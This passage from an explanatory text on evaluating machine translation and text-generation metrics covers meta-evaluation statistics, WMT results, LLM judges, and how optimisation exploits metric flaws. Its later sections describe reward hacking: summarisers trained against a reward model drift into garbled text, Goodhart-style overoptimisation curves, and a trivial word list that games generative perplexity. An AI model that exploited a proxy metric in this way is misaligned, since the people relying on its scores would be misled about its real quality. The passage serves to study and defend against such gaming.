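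*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), which introduced SPA, found that with fewer systems or human ratings, SPA gave more stable results than pairwise accuracy. It also found statistically significant differences between more metrics when using SPA. With five systems, pairwise accuracy can take only 11 values, so different metrics often get the same one. But SPA scores look higher than they should. A metric whose *p*-value was 0.5 for every pair of systems would not help a developer choose between them, yet it would score at least 0.5, and close to 1 if people couldn't separate the systems either.

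Exact ties are rare between system averages but common between single translations. Raters may find no errors in either translation, or may score both 100. Most metrics produce scores with many decimal places and almost never tie, so ordinary pairwise accuracy has to ignore the human ties or count them all as mistakes.

WMT's solution was to give credit for ties and to treat small differences between metric scores as ties too. If *C* is the number of pairs in the right order, *T* the number that both people and the metric tie, and *N* the number of all pairs, then:

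Accuracy with ties = (*C* + *T*) / *N*

Suppose people score three translations of a sentence 100, 100 and 60, and the metric scores them 0.91, 0.90 and 0.70. The metric is right about two of the three pairs, but it scores the two equally rated translations differently. If any difference up to 0.05 counts as a tie, it is right about all three. Metrics use different scales, so researchers choose a separate margin for each one, usually the margin that gives it the highest accuracy. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes this accuracy with ties as the main measure for segments at WMT25, alongside SPA for systems.

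### The size of the difference

Accuracy with ties still counts a one-point preference as fully as a fifty-point one. Pearson's *r* doesn't, but calculating it separately for each segment creates a different problem, as two segments with three translations each can show:

| | Human scores | Metric scores | Pearson's *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy segment | 100, 100, 99 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | −1 |
| Hard segment | 90, 60, 30 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 1 |

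The metric got every large difference right, and its only error was to score a translation 0.01 too high when people had taken off a single point. Yet the average of the two correlations is 0, which makes the metric look useless. This happens because Pearson's *r* adjusts to the spread within each segment, so in the easy segment that point counts as an enormous gap.

Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) as a remedy. For every two translations of the same segment, they calculate the difference in human scores, Δ*h*, and the difference in metric scores, Δ*m*. They then pool the differences from all segments and correlate them:

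PDP = Σ(Δ*h* × Δ*m*) / √(Σ(Δ*h*)² × Σ(Δ*m*)²)

This is Pearson's formula without the averages, which are zero because each pair is counted in both directions. In the example, PDP is 0.999 because the one-point differences are small compared with those of 30 and 60. Accuracy with ties is 67%, since the metric gets one pair right in the easy segment and all three in the hard one.

To compare these measures, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each MQM category that caught every error of that kind and no others. Accuracy with ties, the older measure, tended to give higher scores to the metrics that caught common errors. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors in a category, compared with 0.40 for PDP. PDP gave higher scores to the metrics that caught serious errors, with a correlation of 0.74 with the errors' average weight, compared with 0.30 for accuracy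 with ties. An editor who has to correct every slip might reasonably prefer accuracy with ties, while a hospital might prefer PDP because it is more concerned with serious errors.

Outliers can still distort PDP. If the scores of P, Q, R, S and T belonged to five translations of one segment, PDP would again be 0.99, because Pearson's *r* is the same for a set of scores as for the differences between them. Dilanni and Deutsch found that random errors affected PDP less than accuracy with ties, but a single extreme score affected PDP more. They suggest inspecting the data and capping extreme scores.

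WMT adopted PDP for segments in 2026 and kept SPA for systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, states that the official ranking uses the average of the two scores over the eight language pairs that WMT asked teams to prioritise. It describes PDP as "screen-based", which probably means that PDP compares only translations that a rater saw side by side. Metrics can still rank differently at the two levels. COMET-22 scored slightly higher than chrF on PDP (0.610 to 0.601) but lower on SPA (0.862 to 0.890).

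These formulas all measure agreement, but *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measures how many human ratings a metric can save.

### Metrics that ought to fail

Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so it is hard to tell which measure of agreement is best. One solution is to include metrics that can't judge a translation properly and see how high they rank. Perrella and others introduced such "sentinel" metrics in 2024. They trained models on human ratings but gave each one only the source text, only the reference or only the translation.

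The sentinel with only the source text never receives the translation it is supposed to score. It gives the same mark to every translation of a segment, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Dilanni and Deutsch compared its rank with those of 25 other metrics on English–German translations from WMT24:

| Metric | Pearson's *r*, all scores together | Pearson's *r*, each segment separately | Accuracy with ties | PDP |
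|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text only | 13th | 25th | 25th | 25th |
| Reference only | 15th | 25th | 25th | 25th |
| Translation only | 10th | 11th | 6th | 16th |
| BLEU | 22nd | 22nd | 23rd | 23rd |

When researchers pooled all the scores and calculated one correlation, the source-only sentinel ranked nine places above BLEU. Some texts are hard for every system, and a model can learn to recognise them. A translation of a difficult poem will probably score lower than a translation of "Good morning", so a model that predicts difficulty gets a positive correlation without being able to judge translations. Comparing only translations of the same segment removes this advantage, and both constant sentinels then tie for last place.

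The sentinel with only the translation exposes a different weakness. It can detect awkward English or bad grammar but cannot check the meaning, so it would accept "people like visiting places abroad" as a translation of a sentence about cars. Yet it ranked sixth under accuracy with ties, above COMET-22, which uses the source and a reference. Dilanni and Deutsch suggest that the many small differences between good translations may often be matters of style, and accuracy with ties gives these differences full weight. The sentinel ranked 16th under PDP, which is still above BLEU but much closer to the low rank it should have.

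The sentinels also provide a baseline. Sentinels that gave every translation of a segment the same score got 42.9% under accuracy with ties, because people had tied that share of the pairs. BLEU got 43.1%, probably because its margin for ties was so wide that it tied nearly every pair. Without the sentinels, a reader might have taken 43.1% as a sign of modest ability.

### The limit set by noisy raters

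No metric can be expected to agree perfectly with ratings that are themselves partly random. If each rating is the output's true quality plus an error, then the reliability of the ratings is the share of their variation that comes from true quality. As long as the errors have nothing to do with the metric's scores, they make the ratings vary more without adding to what the two have in common. The observed correlation is therefore lower than the real one:

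*r*(metric, ratings) = *r*(metric, true quality) × √reliability

A perfect metric has a correlation of 1 with true quality, so its highest expected correlation with the ratings is the square root of their reliability. If two raters make independent errors of about the same size, the correlation between them is an estimate of that reliability. At WMT25 it was 0.69 for English–Icelandic and 0.23 for English–Chinese, which gives these limits for a metric at the segment level:

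| Correlation between two raters | Limit against one rater | Limit against the average of two | Limit against the average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Icelandic) | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.23 (Chinese) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

With one rater per translation, a correlation of 0.45 would be poor for Icelandic but close to the limit for Chinese. Averaging several raters raises the limit because their independent errors partly cancel out. The limit is much higher for system averages because they combine hundreds of ratings. A bias that most raters share doesn't cancel out, and a metric that learns that bias from their ratings can exceed the limit without being any closer to true quality.

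The limit also explains how a metric can agree with a rater better than another rater does. For Icelandic, a second rater would correlate at 0.69 with the first, while a metric could reach 0.83. This weakens one argument for PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch treated repeat human evaluations from WMT23 as if they were metrics. For English–German, PDP ranked these evaluations first and second, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth. Dilanni and Deutsch count this in PDP's favour because they assume people judge translations better than metrics do. But one rater's scores are noisy, so a good metric could rightly rank above them.

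*Hy-MT3* shows how noisy ratings can be. Ten professional annotators who had majored in English each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points, so even an average of all ten would be uncertain by about five points. Tencent's LLM judge, TransRubric, varied by only 3.3 points when it scored each translation ten times. The paper calls the program far more consistent than people, but it compares ten different people with repeated runs of one program. Consistency also doesn't show that scores are accurate, since a program that gave every translation 50 would be perfectly consistent.

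The report's other, more informative comparison uses a gold standard, which English translation experts made by revising the annotators' scores and averaging them. The annotators preferred the same translation as the gold standard in 54.7% of pairs on average, and the best annotator did so in 61.3%. TransRubric matched the gold standard in 59.9% of pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators. Some of the annotators' disagreement with the gold standard may come from ties, since people often give two translations the same round number, while an average of ten scores seldom ties.

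Noise in the ratings limits pairwise accuracy too, since even a perfect metric disagrees with the ratings wherever they are wrong. If the ratings put 90% of system pairs in the right order, a metric that ordered 85% correctly, with errors unrelated to the raters' errors, would agree with the ratings on only 78%. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommends that organisers publish an estimate of the upper limit with their results, so readers can see how much metrics could still improve.

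### How certain a correlation is

Ratings aren't the only source of uncertainty. A competition includes a small number of systems, and a different set might give a different correlation. To calculate a confidence interval for *r* from *n* systems, researchers usually convert it to:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

They add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), then convert the two results back into correlations. For a measured correlation of 0.9, the 95% intervals are:

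| Number of systems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

Wei advises using at least five systems, both weak and strong, built in different ways. Judging by the table, five is a bare minimum.

This formula assumes that the scores are spread roughly in a bell shape, and an outlier can make it badly wrong. For the five systems P to T, it gives a reassuring interval of 0.85 to 0.999. A bootstrap instead draws five systems at random from the original five, allowing repeats, calculates *r*, and does this thousands of times. T is missing from about a third of the draws, and in practically all of those *r* is −1. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from −1 to almost 1, which shows that the result depends on a single system.

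Comparing two metrics requires another test. Their correlations with human judgment depend on the same human scores and so rise and fall together, which means overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that the metrics are equally good. WMT long used the Williams test, which accounts for the correlation between the two metrics. WMT counted a metric as a winner if no other metric significantly beat it. Wei notes that nine metrics shared first place for Chinese–English in 2017.

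### Adequacy, fluency and the choice of systems

The choice of systems can also affect which aspect of quality a metric gets credit for. An MQM score adds up errors of adequacy and errors of fluency. Here are two sets of three systems, with lower penalties for better translations:

| System | Adequacy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: K | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| First set: L | 5 | 2 | 7 |
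| First set: M | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Second set: U | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Second set: V | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Second set: W | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the first set, the systems differ mostly in adequacy, so the total puts them in order of adequacy. A metric that measured only adequacy would have a pairwise accuracy of 100%, and one that measured only fluency would have 0%. In the second set, the systems differ mostly in fluency, so these accuracies are reversed. Competition organizers would therefore recommend a different metric for each set, even though the raters' rules and the metrics are the same.

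*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) found this effect in WMT's data, where recent selections of systems favoured metrics that were sensitive to adequacy. It tried to remove the imbalance by adding artificial systems. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, argue that nobody can say what an unbiased selection would look like, because nobody knows the true range of translation systems. They prefer to let organisers choose the balance openly. They define it as:

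β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

β is 0.9 for the first set above and 0.1 for the second. To reach a chosen value, Shayegh and Kazemi give some systems more weight than others when they calculate SPA. The weight of a pair is proportional to the product of its two systems' weights. Many sets of weights might produce the same β, so their algorithm finds the one closest to equal weights. This keeps the result from depending on two or three systems any more than it must.

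They tested the method by adding known amounts of adequacy or fluency information to real metrics. Reweighting changed which kind of metric ranked higher, as intended, without weakening the link with the overall human scores. Reweighting did this better than adding artificial systems.

The right value of β depends on what the translations are for. A publisher of medical leaflets would want a high value, while a publisher of novels might accept a lower one. Dilanni and Deutsch made a similar choice when they assumed that a good measure should rank metrics for accuracy above metrics for fluency, though they didn't express it as a number.

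Reweighting works only if the systems differ in suitable ways. Every pair in the first set has a β of exactly 0.9, so no weights can change the balance. The organisers would have to find another system, such as one that matched K for adequacy but wrote much worse.

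## How well automatic metrics have done, and what happens when systems are trained on them

Most automatic metrics measure how much text an output shares with a reference, predict a rating with a model trained on earlier ratings, or use a large language model (LLM) as a judge. On translation, the newest LLM judges match human judgments most closely. How closely they match depends on the task and on whose judgments researchers collect, and any metric can become unreliable once developers train systems to score well on it.

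### Overlap with a reference

BLEU measures how much of an output appears in a reference. ROUGE, the usual overlap metric for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the output:

ROUGE-*n* = matching *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the reference

If the reference is "people like foreign cars", then "consumers prefer imported cars" contains one of the reference's four words and scores 25%. "People like visiting places abroad" contains two and scores 50%, so ROUGE gives the higher score to the sentence with the wrong meaning, as BLEU did.

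chrF compares runs of one to six characters instead of whole words. It averages precision, *P*, and recall, *R*, over the six lengths, then combines them with more weight on recall:

chrF = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Metrics that match whole words treat "car" in a translation and "cars" in the reference as different words, but chrF counts the letters they share. This helps in languages such as Czech, where one word can have many endings. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, found that chrF often matched or beat trained metrics, while BLEU's correlations with human judgments were low or negative. They also found that ROUGE's default software discards Cyrillic letters, so it fails on Ukrainian regardless of the text's quality.

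BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare words by meaning rather than spelling. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and the metric matches words with similar numbers. "Imported" can then match "foreign", but the score still depends on having a good reference.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

COMET is a neural network that takes the source, the translation and the reference and predicts the rating a person would give the translation. COMET-22 was trained mainly on direct assessment scores that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019. Google's MetricX-25 is built on a 12-billion-parameter language model and was trained on ratings from 2015 to 2023, including MQM penalties.

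Other metrics learn to compare two translations. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post trained one on the differences between people's ratings of each pair. It predicts which translation is better and by how much, and its training encourages it to reverse its answer when their order is swapped. On WMT24 data, it beat otherwise matched metrics that score one translation at a time.

Trained metrics tend to be weaker on languages and subjects missing from their training data. They can also struggle to judge single passages. On WMT25 data, *In the Blind* found that MetricX and two relatives of COMET agreed with people about which translation was better in only 56–58% of pairs. One of these metrics, xCOMET, also marks errors, but its error counts correlated with human scores at only −0.14, compared with −0.69 for the raters' own counts.

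### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, so developers can use it for tasks where nobody has collected ratings. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the method popular with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with experts in 85% of comparisons without ties, while experts agreed with each other in 81%. But GPT-4 sometimes changed its choice when the answers swapped places, and it tended to favour longer answers.

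In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues estimated how much the length of answers had affected a judge's choices and calculated what the win rate would have been with answers of equal length. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also like long answers, but the judge's preference for them was apparently stronger.

LLM judges that agree well with people on chatbot answers don't do so on every task. JUDGE-BENCH, by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, compared LLM judges with people on 20 sets of human judgments. Agreement varied widely with the quality being judged, the raters' expertise and whether a person or a machine had written the text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found similar variation between languages, subjects and rating methods when models applied MQM and ESA.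 On some tasks a model agreed with people as closely as they agreed with each other, though this is a modest achievement where people agree poorly.

### Translation metrics in 2025

WMT25 tested 48 metrics, including a dozen general-purpose language models with a simple prompt. Lavie and colleagues report these averages for the 14 language pairs with references, using soft pairwise accuracy for systems and accuracy with ties for segments:

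| Metric | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | Trained on ratings | 0.572 | 0.494 |

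GPT-4.1 was the best metric for comparing systems, but on segments it scored slightly below a sentinel metric that can't check meaning. Ties may explain part of this. A metric that gave every translation of a segment the same score got 0.193, so raters gave equal scores to only about a fifth of the pairs. A language model that scores in round numbers such as 85 and 90 will tie many more, and accuracy with ties counts each extra tie as a mistake.

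chrF and YiSi-1 did surprisingly well, given that trained metrics had beaten them in recent years. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this, but the texts were longer and harder than before, and the languages were more varied.

Both metrics also depend on good references. The researchers compared language pairs in which raters clearly ranked the human translation first with pairs in which they ranked it below several machine translations. Where the references were poor, chrF's system-level accuracy was about 0.15 lower, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.03 lower.

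No type of metric was dependable at finding disastrous translations, which the researchers defined as those with a human score below 10. Many were in the wrong dialect, language or script. The table gives each metric's F1 score, which combines the share of disasters it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct:

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
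| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Sentinel that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures are less impressive than they look, because the sentinel, which never sees the translations, still gets 76%. So many of the Arabic translations were disastrous that flagging every one would score well. On Serbian, where the sentinel gets 8%, Claude 4 was clearly useful but still missed problems that a second person found.

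Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a lead must be before it is worth believing. The middle column shows the lead that has an 80% chance of being statistically significant by the metric's own scores, and the last column the lead that has an 80% chance of matching a significant difference in human ratings:

| Metric | Significant by the metric | Significant to people |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
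| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A one-point BLEU gain can therefore be statistically significant even if raters wouldn't notice it. These thresholds come from data pooled across 14 language pairs, so they are a rough guide for any single pair.

### Translation metrics in 2026

In 2026 LLM judges led at scoring individual segments as well as whole systems. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* reproduces results in which Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 on PDP and 0.924 on soft pairwise accuracy, compared with 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF. Better models probably account for some of the change since 2025, but the switch to PDP may also have contributed, because PDP hardly penalises a judge for giving the same score to two translations of almost equal quality. An LLM judge based on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 on PDP, below chrF.

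Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, lists each problem in a translation with its type and severity before giving a score out of 100. On the WMT26 data it averaged 0.832 over the two measures, compared with 0.830 for the same Gemini model in the official competition, so the rubric improved the ranking very little. Its main advantage may be that a translator can check the listed problems.

In Tencent's comparison, TransRubric beat seven of ten human annotators, even though experts had built the gold standard from the annotators' scores. But the test used 651 pairs, which leaves an uncertainty of almost four percentage points, so TransRubric's fourth place among the 11 raters could easily have been second or seventh. Its five-point lead over the average annotator is better evidence than its rank.

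The version compared with the annotators used different models from the version tested on WMT26. It averaged scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, and Tencent used the same pair to compare Hy-MT3 with its rivals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its reasoning mode on, came first in that comparison but fourth when an OpenAI model was the judge. The top four were within 0.6 points of each other under the OpenAI judge, so this is only weak evidence that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash favoured its own translations. Evaluators can avoid the doubt by choosing a judge that isn't one of the systems being compared.

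### One judge and two panels of raters

All these figures rest on treating "people" as one group. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested that assumption on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries produced by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and the two panels' ratings were published separately.

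The judge was Qwen2.5, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Narayanan calculated each score from the probabilities the model gave to the digits 1 to 5, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 became 4.4. These are the correlations between its scores and each panel's average, with two comparisons between people:

| Who is compared | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
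| Judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers, so it would seem fairly good or useless depending on which panel a researcher used.

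When Narayanan tried six versions of the model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowdworkers never passed 0.053. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the low agreement with crowdworkers.

Random noise doesn't explain the gap either, because the crowdworkers agreed well with each other. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises the judge's agreement with the experts on coherence from 0.57 to 0.64, but raises its agreement with the crowdworkers only from 0.030 to 0.033.

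The experts and crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18–34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article being summarised. The experts' ratings are therefore more suitable for ranking summarisation systems, because the crowdworkers' contain almost no information about which system is better.

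Narayanan doesn't conclude that the experts were right, and their rating process gives some reason for caution. The experts rated the summaries twice, and saw each other's first scores before the second round. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (like kappa, 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree), rose from 0.41 to 0.71. In the first round, they agreed less than the crowdworkers, who rated once and alone and had an α of 0.49.

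The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt, and it can't show why the panels differed. Few other datasets allow the same test, because most include only a single pooled score. But Freitag and colleagues had found a similar difference between professionals and crowdworkers in translation, so SummEval is unlikely to be an exception.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

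Sometimes one person can defend two different ratings of the same output. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects tests of LLM judges. Suppose human raters must label each of 100 curt replies "rude" or "not rude", but would accept either label. If they always choose "not rude" and the judge always chooses "rude", they never agree, even though the raters would accept all the judge's labels.

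Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, they found that the standard method, which allows only one answer, could lead researchers to choose a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one they would choose using the new method. The new method suits tasks with vague criteria, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know which of two acceptable outputs people prefer.

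Judging research proposals is hard because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare AI safety proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test includes only the 92 pairs where they felt strongly about their choice. People agreed with each other on an estimated 77% of these pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60%.

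Even that figure is barely distinguishable from chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Even the best models may therefore be poor judges of which safety research is worth doing, though only a larger test could confirm this.

### Why optimisation defeats a good metric

Researchers usually measure a metric's agreement with human judgment on ordinary outputs. But training a system on the metric, or using the metric to choose among many candidates, favors outputs with unusually high scores. Some outputs score highly because they are good, and others because the metric overrates them.

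Suppose a metric scores 999 summaries out of 1,000 correctly but gives the remaining one, which is nonsense, the highest possible mark. Tests on ordinary summaries would show almost perfect agreement with people. Now suppose a program writes several summaries of each article and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Summaries written per article | Chance that the program keeps nonsense |
|---|---|
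| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The metric hasn't changed, but the developer has unintentionally searched harder for its mistakes. Training has a similar effect, because a model rewarded for one kind of nonsense will write more of it. An error that was once too rare to affect a correlation can then become common.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several versions of a model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly, letting some drift further from the original model than others. Human raters liked the summaries more after a little training. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the raters liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences. Some summaries from the most heavily trained versions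 were in garbled English, with strings of question marks.

When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they chose with the reward model. ROUGE agreed with raters in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on human examples. For summaries from models trained on human feedback, it agreed in about 50%, no better than guessing, while the reward model agreed in 62%.

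### The shape of the curve

People can't rate outputs at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model labelled pairs of outputs, and smaller "proxy" models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its outputs at each stage with the gold model.

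They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model with *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how much the probabilities of its outputs have changed. If a program writes *n* outputs and keeps the best, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For this method, known as best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the curve:

Gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

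For reinforcement learning, the curve was:

Gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

In both, *α* reflects how fast quality improves at first and *β* how strongly the proxy's flaws pull it down. The curve for best-of-*n* is an upside-down parabola, which peaks when *d* is *α*/2*β*. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25:

| Outputs to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
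| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 outputs gives almost the same quality as choosing from six, but takes several thousand times as much computation. The proxy's score would be much higher, so a developer who watched only that score would think the system was steadily improving.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, reached a higher peak gold score. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-*n* for a similar gain, so the two methods have different safe distances.

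The gold model stands in for people, whose preferences may not follow the same formulas. But Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human raters, so the general shape doesn't depend on using a model in their place.

### A good score for meaningless text

Developers can also get a misleading score without training a system on the metric. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Researchers commonly use perplexity to evaluate diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of adding one word at a time. They compute the perplexity of the diffusion model's output under an older model, usually GPT-2 Large, and treat low "generative perplexity" as a sign of quality.

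Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what is wrong with this. If *G* is the model under test and *R* the model that scores it, the logarithm of generative perplexity, multiplied by the length of the text, equals:

H(*G*) + KL(*G* ‖ *R*)

H(*G*) measures the variety of the model's outputs, and the KL divergence measures how far they differ from what the scoring model would write. The score therefore improves when the model's writing becomes less varied. A program that always produces the one passage to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability gets the best possible score.

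To guard against this, researchers also report entropy, a measure of how varied the words are within each passage. Franca and Tong wrote four simple programs that do well on both measures. One of them, Periodic-400, lists the 400 commonest words and word pieces in order of frequency and then starts again, so every passage it writes is the same:

| Source | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Entropy (higher is more varied) | MAUVE (1 is best) |
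|---|---|---|---|
| Human text from the web | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

The word list scores better than a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters on perplexity and entropy. But MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated passages with a collection of human ones, immediately reveals its flaws.

MAUVE can also fail to distinguish contradictions from harmless paraphrases. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, edited human passages to contradict themselves, and separately paraphrased the same passages without changing their meaning. Measured against its normal variation between samples of human text, one common version of MAUVE moved by 27.6 units for the contradictions and 27.3 for the paraphrases. Generative perplexity moved by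 1.1 and 1.4. The researchers' own metric, CHORD, separated the two clearly, at 84.3 and 6.0. Using several metrics makes a trick like Periodic-400 less likely to succeed, provided that they don't all miss the same fault.

### Keeping a metric useful

The most direct precaution is to keep any metric that will judge a system out of its training. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic rankings in 2025 but not the human ones, shows what can happen otherwise. Lavie and colleagues measured the wider effect at WMT25 by recalculating each metric's accuracy without the systems that might have trained on metrics:

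| Metric | All systems | Without systems that might have trained on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

When some systems were left out, COMET-22 recovered most of what it had lost relative to chrF. Doing so also changes how hard the comparison is, but that would probably have affected chrF and GPT-4.1 too, and their results barely changed.

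The sentinel gained most, although nobody is likely to have trained a translation system on it. It was trained on the same kind of ratings as COMET, so it probably shares some of COMET's weaknesses. A team that trains on COMET and then tests with a closely related metric is therefore not really using an independent test. A different type of metric, such as chrF or an LLM judge from another family, would be better.

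Choosing a system by its score on a metric counts here as training on that metric. A team that builds 50 versions of a chatbot and keeps the highest-scoring one has optimised for the metric, even if no version was trained on it. The winner's score will be too high for the same reason that the best of 27 private versions scored too high on Arena, so the team needs a second metric, or human judges, to find out how good the winner is.

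A team should also recheck how well a metric agrees with people whenever the system changes, since ROUGE went from slightly useful to useless between two generations of summariser. This check requires blind human judgments of the new system's outputs, because old outputs don't contain its faults. The outputs judged should include a random sample and a separate set of the highest-scoring ones, where the metric's mistakes are most likely to be concentrated. If the metric's scores have risen but people's ratings haven't, the team should go back to an earlier version of the system or collect new ratings and retrain the metric.

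Eigler and colleagues offer a cheaper first check. They have a language model damage human-written texts at six levels, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and test whether a metric's scores fall as the damage increases. For questions in Czech, the check ranked metrics much as human judgments did, with correlations of up to 0.96. For English–Czech translation, where most systems are good and hard to separate, every correlation was below 0.5. The check also covers only the kinds of damage requested, so it can't reveal other ways a system has learned to exploit a metric during training.

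## Combining a few human judgments with many automatic scores

Developers can score every output with an automatic metric, ask people to judge a random sample of those outputs, and use the human judgments to correct the metric's bias.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) was apparently the first paper to apply this idea to generated text. The idea comes from statistics, where a measurement that is easy to collect and makes the estimate of a harder-to-collect one more precise is called a control variate. More recent work uses a general version called prediction-powered inference. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, Gao and colleagues use it to compare two translation systems.

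### Correcting the metric

Suppose developers want to know how much better system A is than system B. Both systems translate the same 2,000 segments, and a metric scores all 4,000 translations. Raters then score both translations of 200 segments, which a computer has picked at random. The human difference for a segment is A's human score minus B's, and the metric difference is A's metric score minus B's. The estimate of A's lead is:

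Estimate = λ*m*_U + (*h*_L − λ*m*_L)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *m*_U | Average metric difference on the 1,800 unjudged segments | 3.0 |
| *m*_L | Average metric difference on the 200 judged segments | 5.0 |
| *h*_L | Average human difference on the 200 judged segments | 2.0 |
| λ | Weight given to the metric | 0.5 |

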